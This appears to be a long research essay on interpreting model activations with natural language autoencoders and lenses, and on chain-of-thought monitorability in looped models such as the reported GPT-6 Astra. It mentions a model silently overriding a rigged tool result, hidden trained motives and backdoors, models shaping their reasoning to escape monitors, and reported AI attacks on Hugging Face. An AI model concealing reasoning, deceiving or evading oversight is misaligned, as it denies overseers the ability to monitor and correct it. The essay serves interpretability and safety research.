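People can read the text that a language model feeds back to itself, but a loop inside a network passes on lists of numbers. Several groups have built tools that turn such lists into sentences. The most ambitious is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released in May 2026.

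### From an activation to a sentence and back

An NLA is a pair of language models, both made from copies of the model under study. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, call them the verbaliser and the reconstructor. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, in the place where it would normally receive a word, and writes a text, z, of four or five short passages. The reconstructor reads only that text and produces a list of numbers, AR(z), that should match the original activation. Training tries to make the mismatch small:

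loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖².

Nobody tells the verbaliser what the activation means. The hope is that if the reconstructor can recover the activation from a text, the text also describes the activation well.

Plain copies of the model write nonsense at first, because they have never been given an activation in place of a word. To give training a warm start, the researchers cut passages of text off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to list what a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. They then trained the verbaliser to write the list from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the list.

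The verbaliser is then trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several explanations of the same activation, and the reward for each is the negative of its reconstruction error. Training makes the better explanations more likely, while the reconstructor learns to recover activations from the new texts. A penalty for moving too far from the warm-start style helps keep the English readable. In some early runs without a warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving.

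The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (loss of the NLA) / (loss from always guessing the average activation).

A score of 0 means doing no better than guessing the average, and 1 is perfect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report scores of 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training. At 0.7, the squared error is still 30 per cent of what guessing the average would give.

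### What the explanations have revealed

When asked to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit". NLA explanations of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. To test whether this mattered, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the explanation, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break. The edit worked about half the time, and the most common new endings were "mouse" and "house". Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a different layer.

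In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations at successive tokens suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and gone back to it. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this interpretation. The explanations had identified both answers but not how strongly each influenced the output. The graphs showed that the model drew on both, but more strongly on its own.

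NLAs can help researchers decide where to look. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time, and auditors with other tools less than 3 per cent. The explanations often include invented details. In the couplet example, they contained quotations that were nowhere in the prompt. Anthropic therefore reads the explanations for recurring themes and tries to confirm those themes by other means.

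### Does a good reconstruction prove that the description is true?

A robustness test in August 2026 addressed this question directly. The experimenters trained one NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in the normal way. For another, they asked Claude to include false statements in the warm-start texts. For instance, a passage about Latin American textile art came with the claim that the craft began in fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages. After reinforcement learning, a judge model checked the statements in each NLA's explanations against the original passages and counted a statement as plausible if it was true of the passage.

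| Warm start | Variance explained at the end | Plausible statements at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. Reinforcement learning also made the normal NLA less truthful than it had been after the warm start, when 21 per cent of its statements were plausible.

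Successful reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that a description is true. The reconstructor needs a text that distinguishes one activation from others, and a false text can do that if it is consistently false. If a verbaliser wrote "medieval pottery" whenever a passage was about tax law, the reconstructor could learn to produce the tax-law activation from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues as a matter of principle that success shows that the text identifies the activation, which is weaker than describing it. Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, had an early sign of the problem. As *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recounts, Chalnev's explanations picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round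 trip from activation to text and back worked, and simple linear probes still classified the same activations better.

A few true words may also account for much of the score. Even when Claude was writing falsehoods, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. An NLA whose warm-start texts covered only the end of each passage scored 0.67, close to the normal result.

The test used only one small model and a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe for that model. Training also removed material that was merely useless. When every warm-start text ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 rounds. The NLA for Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often: 64 per cent of its claims about a passage's theme were true, though only 24 per cent of its claims about details were. Its reconstruction score was 0.61, lower than that of either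 NLA in the table, so a higher reconstruction score does not always mean that an NLA makes more true claims.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their NLAs were passing information through hidden codes in the wording of the explanations. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling them or translating them into French lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so the information seems to lie in the meaning of the text. An explanation could pass these tests and still be wrong, because a false claim such as "medieval pottery" keeps its meaning in French. Deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify which individual claims were true.

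The steering results are better evidence because they test what the activation does, but they can still be interpreted in more than one way. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had been asked for an odd number, but its instructions indicated that even numbers earned a reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, and steering with the edited explanation made odd answers more common. They took this as evidence that the NLA had captured one of the model's beliefs. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit would have the same effect on a representation of the instructions, or on a simple tendency towards one kind of output.

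### Asking questions and labelling neurons

An NLA describes activations without a question to guide it, whereas an activation oracle answers specific questions, such as "What language is this text in?" *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the usual design, in which a fine-tuned copy of the model receives a question together with the activations for every token of a text. Researchers train it on questions whose answers they already know, for example because they wrote the instructions the model was following. An oracle can fail to report a concept that is present in the activations, or guess an answer from the question. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, rewording a question shifted the scores by up to 10 per cent, and the oracles sometimes confidently made up answers.

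In 2023, OpenAI researchers used GPT-4 to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL automatically. They gave it the passages that most strongly activated each neuron and asked what the passages had in common. The answer, such as "legal clauses", became the neuron's label. To score a label, they gave another language model only the label and a new passage, and had it predict how active the neuron would be at each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activity. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored 0.8 or more (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*).

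Correlation ignores scale, so predictions that are always twice too large would still score a perfect 1. This matters in a feedback system because doubling a gain can turn a loop that settles into one that diverges. The more demanding tests in Feldhus and Kopf's survey switch a neuron on artificially and check whether the output changes as the label implies. These tests cover the neuron's effects as well as its causes, but still only one neuron at a time. At the time of the survey, automatically describing the way many parts work together was still an open problem.

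### Why accurate readings do not fix the rule

All these tools mainly describe states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that an NLA reads out what an activation encodes at one point, and currently gives no insight into how representations combine across layers or which algorithms the model implements. They also raise a worry, which they call speculative, that some information may be "unverbalizable". For example, a model with an implanted backdoor might be unable to put the trigger into words even though other methods can detect it. They had not yet found this to be an obstacle in their audits.

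Suppose a tool had none of these faults. A recurrent network reads the numbers 2, 5 and 9, and after each one the tool correctly reports that the network's memory holds that number. Several update rules fit these reports.

| Rule | After 2 | After 5 | After 9 | After 4 | After 1 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the largest number so far | 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Keep the latest number | 2 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
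| Keep the largest of the last three | 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 |

After three inputs, a reader has a perfect record and still can't predict what the network will do with a 4. Incomplete reports are not to blame, since a network that follows either of the first two rules needs to store only one number. The fourth input eliminates the second rule, but the first and third agree until the sixth. (A network that follows the third rule must also remember some smaller numbers, so a fuller report would expose it sooner.)

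Describing changes instead of states would not help here. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and those of the original, and recovered the secret word from most of the fine-tuned models. Someone could apply the same method to the difference between two passes of a loop, but in the example the tool would output "up by 3" and "up by 4", which fit all three rules equally well.

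Readings can still help a researcher find the rule by suggesting candidates and showing which ones hold when the researcher tries new inputs or edits the state. But choosing those inputs and edits is a separate task from translating activations, and a better translator would not do it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, a 2026 paper on making explanations verifiable, makes a similar distinction. It counts a claim as faithful if the claim is true of the activation and grounded in it, whether or not the claim describes what the model goes on to compute.

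### Reading a looped model pass by pass

*Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* lists the methods that earlier studies used to examine individual passes. These include several kinds of lens, fixed-point analysis and scoring the answer after each pass, but no NLA or oracle. The lenses turn a state into a ranking of single words, which is a much cruder description than an NLA produces, but they are enough to test the argument about rules.

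*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for readable steps in Huginn, a model that runs a block of four layers repeatedly. Lu and colleagues gave it sums such as 2 × 3 + 1 and told it to answer without showing its working. If Huginn solves this sum in steps, 6 should become prominent in the early passes and 7 later. Huginn got only 19 per cent of such sums right, so they studied 67 that it answered correctly and in which the intermediate result and the answer were both single digits.

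Both numbers rose quickly in the first few passes, but the final answer was ahead of the intermediate one, contrary to the expected order. In most examples the two swapped places at around the sixth pass. This could mean that the model was reconsidering its answer, but Lu and colleagues did not test that.

The words also depended on the lens. Lu and colleagues used the logit lens and a coda lens, which passes the state through the model's final layers before the output layer. After the fourth layer of the block, the logit lens gave words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens gave digits for the same state. After the first layer, the logit lens gave mostly digits and the coda lens gave words like "answer" and "clarification". A researcher using only one lens could have concluded that half of the loop had nothing to do with arithmetic. Lu and colleagues therefore treat their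 result as limited evidence against readable steps, since better tools might still find some.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, had better tools. Their lens measures how a small change in a state affects a later state, averages this over 1,000 passages, and uses the average to carry the state forward before translating it into words:

J = average of ∂h(later) / ∂h(now).

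When the larger Ouro model processed the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", the lens showed words such as "boots" and "footwear" on the first pass. On the second it showed "Italy", which does not appear in the prompt, and "Italy" remained on the third and fourth. When Huginn processed a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" became readable by the second or third pass and stayed readable for the rest of the sixteen.

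Neither model works out the concept and then keeps it, although that is the natural summary of these readings. The readings look alike because the right concept appears in each model and then stays.

Ouro rebuilds a concept on every pass, because each pass ends in something close to a prediction, which the next pass has to convert back. Wang and Reid found "Italy" in the middle of both the second and third passes, but their lens could not carry it from one to the other. When they changed a concept in Ouro, they had to repeat the change on every remaining pass, because each pass tended to restore the original concept.

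Huginn receives the text again on every pass, so its "Tokyo" could be carried over from earlier passes or recalculated each time. To find out, Wang and Reid stopped supplying the text after the seventh pass. The answer's typical rank among all the words fell from 11 to 2,749 in one pass, and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance. Removing an input that the model has always had might break it, so their second experiment is more convincing. They replaced the text with a version that differed by one word and had a different answer. Huginn gave the new text's answer in all 30 trials, even when the swap came at the twelfth of sixteen passes. The old answer faded within about two passes.

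A correct description of Huginn is therefore "Each pass computes the answer again from the text, and the state retains the old answer for about two passes." This is barely longer than the wrong description, and it lets a reader predict the effect of changing the text at a late pass. It also fits the evidence that Huginn's state settles at a point that depends on the text and not on where the state started. However, this description came from the interventions and could not have been inferred from sixteen accurate readings of "Tokyo".

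The readings were more useful for explaining a mistake. Asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002, Ouro correctly answered the lira. "Italy" became more prominent over its passes, while "euro" peaked on the second pass and then declined. Huginn answered "the Euro", and "Italy" hardly appeared in its states, so it probably never identified the country.

Even a trend across passes can come from the tool used to measure it. Wang and Reid's lens for Huginn is reliable only for the one or two passes before the state it aims at. When they used lenses aimed at four of the sixteen passes, concepts seemed to accumulate over the loop. With a lens for every pass, the level was roughly flat after the first few passes, so the statement "the model gathers more ideas on each pass" would have described an artefact of the lenses.

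### Patterns that appear without the loop

Some models loop by feeding their hidden states back in as input instead of repeating layers. Coconut and CODI are two methods for training models to do this in place of writing out a chain of thought, with the hidden states going where words normally would. Earlier researchers translated these states into words and found the intermediate results of sums, which they took as evidence that the loop works like scratch paper.

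Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, checked this against a version without the loop. It had the same number of extra positions before the answer, but they held fixed learned tokens instead of states fed back in. The intermediate results were readable more often in this version than in CODI. On a second task, following links through a graph, Coconut's states first seemed to spread over several possible routes and then to concentrate on the right one. The version without the loop showed the same pattern.

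Aswal and colleagues then removed the extra positions during testing. Coconut's accuracy on the graph task barely changed, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, so it could solve the task without the states that had looked like a search. On arithmetic, accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent, so the states mattered there. The readings alone would not have revealed this difference. These experiments used GPT-2 Small, and larger models may rely on their loops differently. Still, any claim that readable steps reveal a loop's method needs the same kind of comparison.

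### A model that kept writing the wrong answer

"Answer thrashing" is Anthropic's name for a failure in which a model repeatedly writes an answer that contradicts its own working. In one case, every calculation in Claude Opus 4.6's chain of thought came to 24, but the model kept answering 48, in text that sounded more and more frustrated. Anthropic described this in the model welfare section of Opus 4.6's system card, the safety document released with the model. *Answer Thrashing*, a summary of the system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports the behaviour in about 0.01 per cent of transcripts and says the model usually recovers. In one of its examples, the model kept writing 81.0 milliwatts when the answer was 405 or 810. In another, it kept typing the wrong variable name in a program.

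Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had suspected that Opus 4.6 had memorised maths problems with incorrect answers, and they used an NLA to examine the case of 24 and 48. The tool suits this case because the written reasoning clearly does not explain the output. The rule also matters more here than any single state.

At least two rules would produce the same transcript. The wording of the problem may call up a memorised 48 each time, regardless of the earlier attempts. Or each 48 on the page may make another 48 more likely, since language models tend to continue patterns in their text. Feedback causes the repetition only under the second rule. A perfect NLA could output "about to write 48, although the working gives 24" just before each wrong answer under either rule.

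To separate these two causes, someone could delete the earlier 48s from the transcript, leave the calculations in place, and let the model continue. If the problem itself leads the model to 48, the model should write 48 about as often as before, but if earlier 48s make later ones more likely, 48 should become less common. Both causes could also act together, and then an explanation would need to include their relative strengths to predict when the model recovers.

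## Can a model put its own repeated computation into words?

A language model can describe its own computation by explaining afterwards, when asked, how it reached an answer, or by writing out its reasoning before it answers. The two texts may look the same, but only reasoning written before the answer can have helped to produce it.

### A carry that never took place

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how it had done this, it said it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to get 9.

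Children learn to add this way, but *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced the calculation with attribution graphs and found a different method. Two groups of features worked in parallel. One estimated the size of the sum. The other used only the last digits, and in effect stored the fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Later layers combined the two results.

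| | The method Claude described | The method its circuits used |
|---|---|---|
| Last digits | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 and carry 1 | 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 |
| Size | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | somewhere from 88 to 97 |
| Answer | 95 | 95, the only number in that range ending in 5 |
| Answer if someone changes the last-digit result to 7 | 87, because there is nothing to carry | 97 |

The range in the table is only an example. Any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so the estimate doesn't have to be precise. Both methods give the right answer, so someone who saw only Claude's answers could not tell which one it had used. The two descriptions differ in what they imply about an intervention, as the last row shows.

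The school method of addition is a feedback computation, since the carry from one column becomes part of the input to the next. Claude therefore described a loop, although its network had run two computations in parallel. That description would have been accurate for the recurrent network that MIPS turned into a program for binary addition, because that network stored a carry.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition separately. It learned to explain addition from text in which people describe the school method, but it learned to add using whatever method training found for predicting the right digits. Ordinary training doesn't compare the explanation with the circuits. This evidence comes from one older model and one kind of sum, but it shows that a fluent, correct-sounding report can describe the wrong algorithm.

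### Training models to report on themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on tens of thousands of example explanations, using existing interpretability methods to determine the correct explanations. The models learned to describe what information an internal feature encodes, how internal activations affect what the model does, and how much particular parts of the input influence the output.

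The trained models could also explain cases outside their training data. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even a much more capable one. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that a model has some privileged access to its own workings, and they attribute part of the success to that access.

The model's explanations can only be as accurate as the methods used to produce the answers it is trained and scored on. For example, removing a component can make it look unimportant because other components compensate for its removal. If a researcher used that test to produce the training examples, the model would learn to repeat the mistake about itself, and the scoring would count the mistake as correct.

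The three tasks cover what a feature stands for, what changes when an activation changes, and which words mattered. None requires a model to describe a repeated computation. A model could get all three right and still be unable to state the rule it applies at each step, just as correct readings of 2, 5 and 9 were consistent with several update rules.

Such a test would be hard to build because it needs a network that can write sentences and whose loop somebody already understands. The networks with the best-understood loops, such as the pair of units that stores a running maximum, can't write. Huginn, a language model, may be the best candidate so far. Wang and Reid swapped its input text and found that it works out an answer again on every pass. Someone could train Huginn to describe what its passes do, then check whether its description predicts the result of a swap left out of the training.

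### When the text is part of the loop

If Claude had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" before it answered, it could have read the 1 from its own text. An experimenter could test this by changing the text to "carry 0" and letting the model continue. If the answer became 85, it depended at least partly on the written carry. If it stayed at 95, the model got the tens digit from somewhere else.

In a long enough calculation, a standard transformer has to use its text in this way, because a later layer's output can reach an earlier layer only through a generated token. If a(ℓ, t) is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, then

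a(ℓ, t) depends on a(ℓ−1, 1), a(ℓ−1, 2), …, a(ℓ−1, t).

Every step of a calculation moves up at least one layer, so a model with L layers can do at most L layers of work in sequence between one token and the next, and at most L × T layers of work while writing T tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) concludes that long serial chains of thinking have to pass through the written text. If each of 100 layers could do one step, a calculation with 1,000 dependent steps would take at least ten tokens.

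The limit applies only when each step needs the result of the one before. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions, but a network could add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and finish in ten rounds. There is no known shortcut for some other calculations, such as squaring a number, keeping the remainder after dividing by a very large number whose factors are unknown, and repeating this 1,000 times.

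Models need to write out their reasoning long before they reach this limit. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models a list of keys and asked for the sum of their values, then searched for the longest list on which they were right at least 80 per cent of the time. When they had to answer directly, none of four large models, ranging from Gemma3 27B to Kimi K2 (about a trillion weights), could handle more than six keys. Adding in pairs would sum eight values in three rounds, so a shortage of layers alone can't explain this. In the same study, models could handle much longer lists when they wrote out their reasoning.

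The written text is, in one sense, a complete record of what the loop carries forward. Someone could erase all of a standard transformer's activations after each token, recompute them from the text so far, and get the same probabilities for the next token, apart from rounding.

The text only partly explains the computation, though. It leaves out the rule, which is the network itself, and most of the work done between two tokens doesn't appear in the words. The model may also use a word in something other than its ordinary meaning, or write down a step that has no effect on what follows. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, kept reaching 24 in its written working but answering 48. A chain of thought also describes only a single run. It may include a rule, such as "double it and subtract 3 each time", but the reader has to check whether the network follows that rule by changing one of the numbers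 and seeing what the model writes next.

Written reasoning also helps only if the model writes down what it needs to remember. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested how far models can count before they fail. Letting the models reason in writing improved their tracking of a changing situation in 12 of 13 cases, but the median effect on counting was zero. In six open-weight models, the early layers still carried a weakened signal of the count after the model had begun to fail, but that signal did not reach the answer. The paper's hypothesis is that a chain of thought can replace an internal state only where the model can name that state. The measurements are rough, since two tests of the same model could differ by 20 to 30 per cent. If the hypothesis is right, an agent that never writes down its running state will fail after some number of steps, and the size of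 its context window will not predict when.

### More steps between the words

Looping lets a model run more layers for each token without adding weights. The converted Llama, for example, runs 14 layers with one pass and 200 with 32 passes. If each layer does one step, a calculation with 1,000 dependent steps needs at least 72 tokens with one pass but only 5 with 32. The model may still write the other 67 tokens, but it no longer needs them, so a reader can be less sure that the steps it writes are the ones it used. Theorists have proved that a looped transformer can in principle simulate T steps of a chain of thought with T loops.

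Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed comparing designs by their opaque serial depth, which is how much computation a system can do in sequence without passing through readable text. Anyone who knows the architecture, the training recipe and the intended settings can work out this depth before training starts. However, the depth is an upper limit, and a model may use very little of it. Redwood Research therefore recommends using it alongside tests of what models can do without written reasoning and of how well monitors can follow them.

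Counting layers can also mislead because some layers hardly change the prediction. Vegesna and Dahal (2026), in *Computational depth is all you need*, estimate how many layers matter by applying the logit lens after each one. They find the layer where the lens's prediction is furthest from the model's final prediction, then the first later layer where the two nearly agree. The model's effective depth is the number of layers up to and including that later layer, so if it is layer 70 of 100, the effective depth is 70.

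Developers have a commercial reason to want deeper models. A model that thinks in text has to express each step in tokens, and a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, far less than the thousands of numbers in a hidden state. Vegesna and Dahal argue that chain of thought makes models run longer when they should be deeper. They note that leading models still have around 100 layers, about as many as GPT-3 had six years earlier, and that their own small language models kept improving up to 128 layers.

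A developer who wants a deeper ordinary model has to train one, which is slow and expensive. With a looped model, the developer can train with a few passes and then run more. But this often fails. Ouro, for example, became less accurate when it ran for more passes than in training.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

These questions became public on 1 September 2026, when the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, Astra, with recurrent depth. The report relied on an anonymous source who knew about the model's development. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the report compared OpenAI's approach to the one Geiping and colleagues used for Huginn.

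The news alarmed safety researchers. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt as saying that, if true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in a model's activations, where people can't reliably read it. *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to work out what happened when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

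Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence. Other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the use of recurrence to keep the model's reasoning legible.

If the figure is right, it rules out the most worrying possibility, because Astra would still have to write during any long serial calculation. If GPT-4 had 100 layers, which would be typical, Astra would run at most 200 for each token. A calculation of 1,000 dependent steps would then take GPT-4 at least ten tokens and Astra at least five.

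Many of the critics accepted that Astra's own reasoning might be no harder to follow. Kahn reports that they feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could read any of the steps. A promise to stay within a factor of two does not address that fear, because it covers only one company and one model.

The figure is also compatible with a large change in what the model can do between tokens. In one outside test, OpenAI's models had to give the final value of a variable after a series of updates such as "d = a + d", without writing any reasoning. Astra could follow a series about seven times as long as GPT-4 could before its success rate fell to half, and about four times as long as GPT-5.6 Sol, the next best. This doesn't contradict Pachocki, because a model can make better use of the layers it has, and models that failed at seven keys in 2025 clearly had room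 to improve.

A second, more serious possible explanation is that a hidden calculation continues from one token to the next without going through the words. Transformers store each layer's results so that later tokens can read them, and some looped designs save memory by using one store for several passes. In such a design, the first pass on a new token could read what the last pass on the previous token stored, and the number of layers per token would no longer limit the length of the calculation. The test result fits either explanation.

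OpenAI released Astra within days, and its system card reported that the model was harder to monitor than earlier ones. A monitor that saw only the prompts and the chain of thought caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehaviour than of previous models', partly because Astra writes less reasoning. Monitors that also saw the model's actions did better, and OpenAI uses that kind in practice.

Astra also had far more control over its written reasoning. OpenAI tests this by telling a model how to write its chain of thought and checking whether it complies. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied 60.9 per cent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent. A low score is reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning on request probably can't do so to mislead a monitor either.

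The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well Astra does maths without written reasoning. AISI estimated that Astra could solve problems that take a person about 30 minutes, well above the trend for earlier GPT models. The system card warns that some test problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would make the estimate too high.

Another result in the system card supports the argument that hard reasoning has to appear in the text. OpenAI gave Astra an unrelated maths problem to solve secretly alongside its main task. Astra could solve the problem, but a monitor looking for secret reasoning detected it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't do reasoning complex enough to need a chain of thought without being detected.

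OpenAI attributes the fall in monitorability to Astra's greater intelligence, and says that neither recurrent depth nor training pressure on the chain of thought caused it. Critics reply that the fall was larger than would be expected from the trend in capabilities, and that something else must have contributed. To settle this, someone would need to train two versions of Astra that differ only in whether they loop, and compare their monitorability.

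The architecture is only partly confirmed. A week after the report, Raschka (2026) still called it a rumour in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, and questioned whether looping was related to hidden reasoning. On 5 December, draganover (2026) wrote in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* that Astra is "reportedly" a looped transformer.

### Why models need to write less

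OpenAI returned to the question in November with *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), a study of how models become harder to monitor. It examines how a model's abilities without a chain of thought, and its control over the chain of thought it writes, change with pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models.

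Some architectural changes and lower perplexity in the base model (the model before fine-tuning) improved reasoning without written text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that it is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a model can be monitored through its chain of thought, but concludes that this monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent.

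The finding about architecture is in some tension with OpenAI's defence of Astra but doesn't contradict it, because architecture can matter in general even if the small amount of looping in Astra matters very little. The finding about perplexity may be more important, because developers aim for lower perplexity in pretraining. A company could avoid looping altogether and still end up with a model that needs to write less.

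A plausible reason is that most text gives results without showing the working. To predict the number that follows "36 + 59 =", a model has to work out the sum before it writes anything, so a model that can compute more between tokens can predict text better. draganover collects further evidence that models built from base models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought, and argues that every leading developer should publish both perplexity and performance without a chain of thought. The evidence is a correlation, and larger models tend to do better on both measures.

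Earlier work suggests how quickly this ability grows with model size. *Tentative claim* quotes a study that fitted a trend to the results of 35 open-weight models. The study measured each model's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time without written reasoning. Doubling this horizon took about 4.2 times as many parameters. At that rate, a model with 100 times as many parameters would have a horizon about nine times as long.

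*Tentative claim* first suggested that looping would make chain-of-thought monitoring almost useless if it increased effective depth eightfold, but later withdrew that wording. The revised version puts the danger point closer to a 100,000-fold increase in effective parameters. At the fitted rate, that increase would double the horizon eight times, making it about 260 times as long. The revised version says looping would probably supply only a small fraction of that increase, though it is uncertain how many extra parameters a given amount of looping is worth.

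AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, based on outside testing of unreleased models. OpenAI's results point in the same direction, but AISI's report is not a test of looping.

It may be possible to train models to write more informative reasoning. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for its mutual information with the model's output. This measures how much reading the chain of thought, C, reduces uncertainty about the output, Y:

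I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C).

Suppose a model answers "yes" or "no" equally often, so the entropy of its answers, H(Y), is 1 bit. If someone who reads its chain of thought can predict each answer with 90 per cent confidence, the chain of thought has removed about 0.53 bits of uncertainty and about 0.47 bits remain.

The method uses no monitor during training, so it does not teach the model to satisfy one. Bakker and Anwar tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because earlier training had compressed it. Monitorability improved in all three. In models whose reasoning had not been degraded, the method also helped monitors predict unsafe responses and made the chain of thought more relevant to the final answer.

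A chain of thought can score well on this measure without describing how the network computes. Claude's story about carrying the 1 would have been perfectly informative if it had come before the answer, because any reader would have known the answer would be 95.

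## Is the limit one of principle?

Most of the failures described so far could have practical causes. A tool read out states when the question was about the rule, or a model had learned to describe a method it did not use. Better tools and training might fix these. But some philosophers and scientists have given more general reasons to think that certain feedback systems can't be put into words. If sound, those reasons would hold however good the tools became.

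### When cause runs in a circle

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that the governor on a steam engine is a better model for the mind than a computer is. James Watt designed the governor to keep the engine's flywheel turning at a constant speed. He attached a vertical spindle to the flywheel and hung two arms from it, each with a metal ball on the end. When the flywheel speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the arms rise. A linkage then partly closes the steam valve, and the engine slows. When the flywheel slows down, the arms drop and the valve opens.

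A computer could do the same job. Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, quotes van Gelder's description of an imaginary version. It measures the speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much to change the pressure and how far to move the valve, and moves the valve. Then it starts again.

Watt's governor never carries out these steps. The angle of its arms and the speed of the engine determine each other at every moment. Van Gelder concluded that "the angle of the arms represents the speed" is the wrong kind of description for such a system. He preferred coupled equations, in which the rate of change of each quantity depends on the other. He was writing about minds rather than prose, but his argument casts doubt on both state descriptions and any rule description that puts causes before effects.

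Bechtel replies that the governor has three working parts, each relying on different physics. Steam drives the flywheel, centrifugal force lifts the arms, and a linkage moves the valve. The valve can't respond to speed directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into something the linkage could use. The angle of the arms therefore stands for the speed, even though it lags behind the speed and helps to change it. In *Dynamics and Decomposition*, Bechtel (1997) accepts that these parts don't match the computer's steps. Someone who guessed the steps from the task alone would describe the wrong device, much as Claude did when it described carrying the 1.

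Van Gelder's own account of how the governor works is in ordinary sentences, and it is easy to follow. So circular causation doesn't by itself prevent an explanation in words. The difficulty is again one of size, as a simplified governor shows. Let s be how far the speed is above its target and a how far the arms are above their normal position:

s(t+1) = s(t) − k·a(t)

a(t+1) = ½a(t) + ½s(t)

At each step, the arms move halfway towards the position that matches the speed, and the valve cuts the speed by k times the arms' height. If the speed starts 8 units too high and k is 0.5, it falls to about 3.4 units below the target, then swings back and settles. If k is 1, the swings never die away, and if k is 1.5, they grow by about 12 per cent at each step. The description "The speed lifts the arms, and the arms cut the speed" is true in all three cases.

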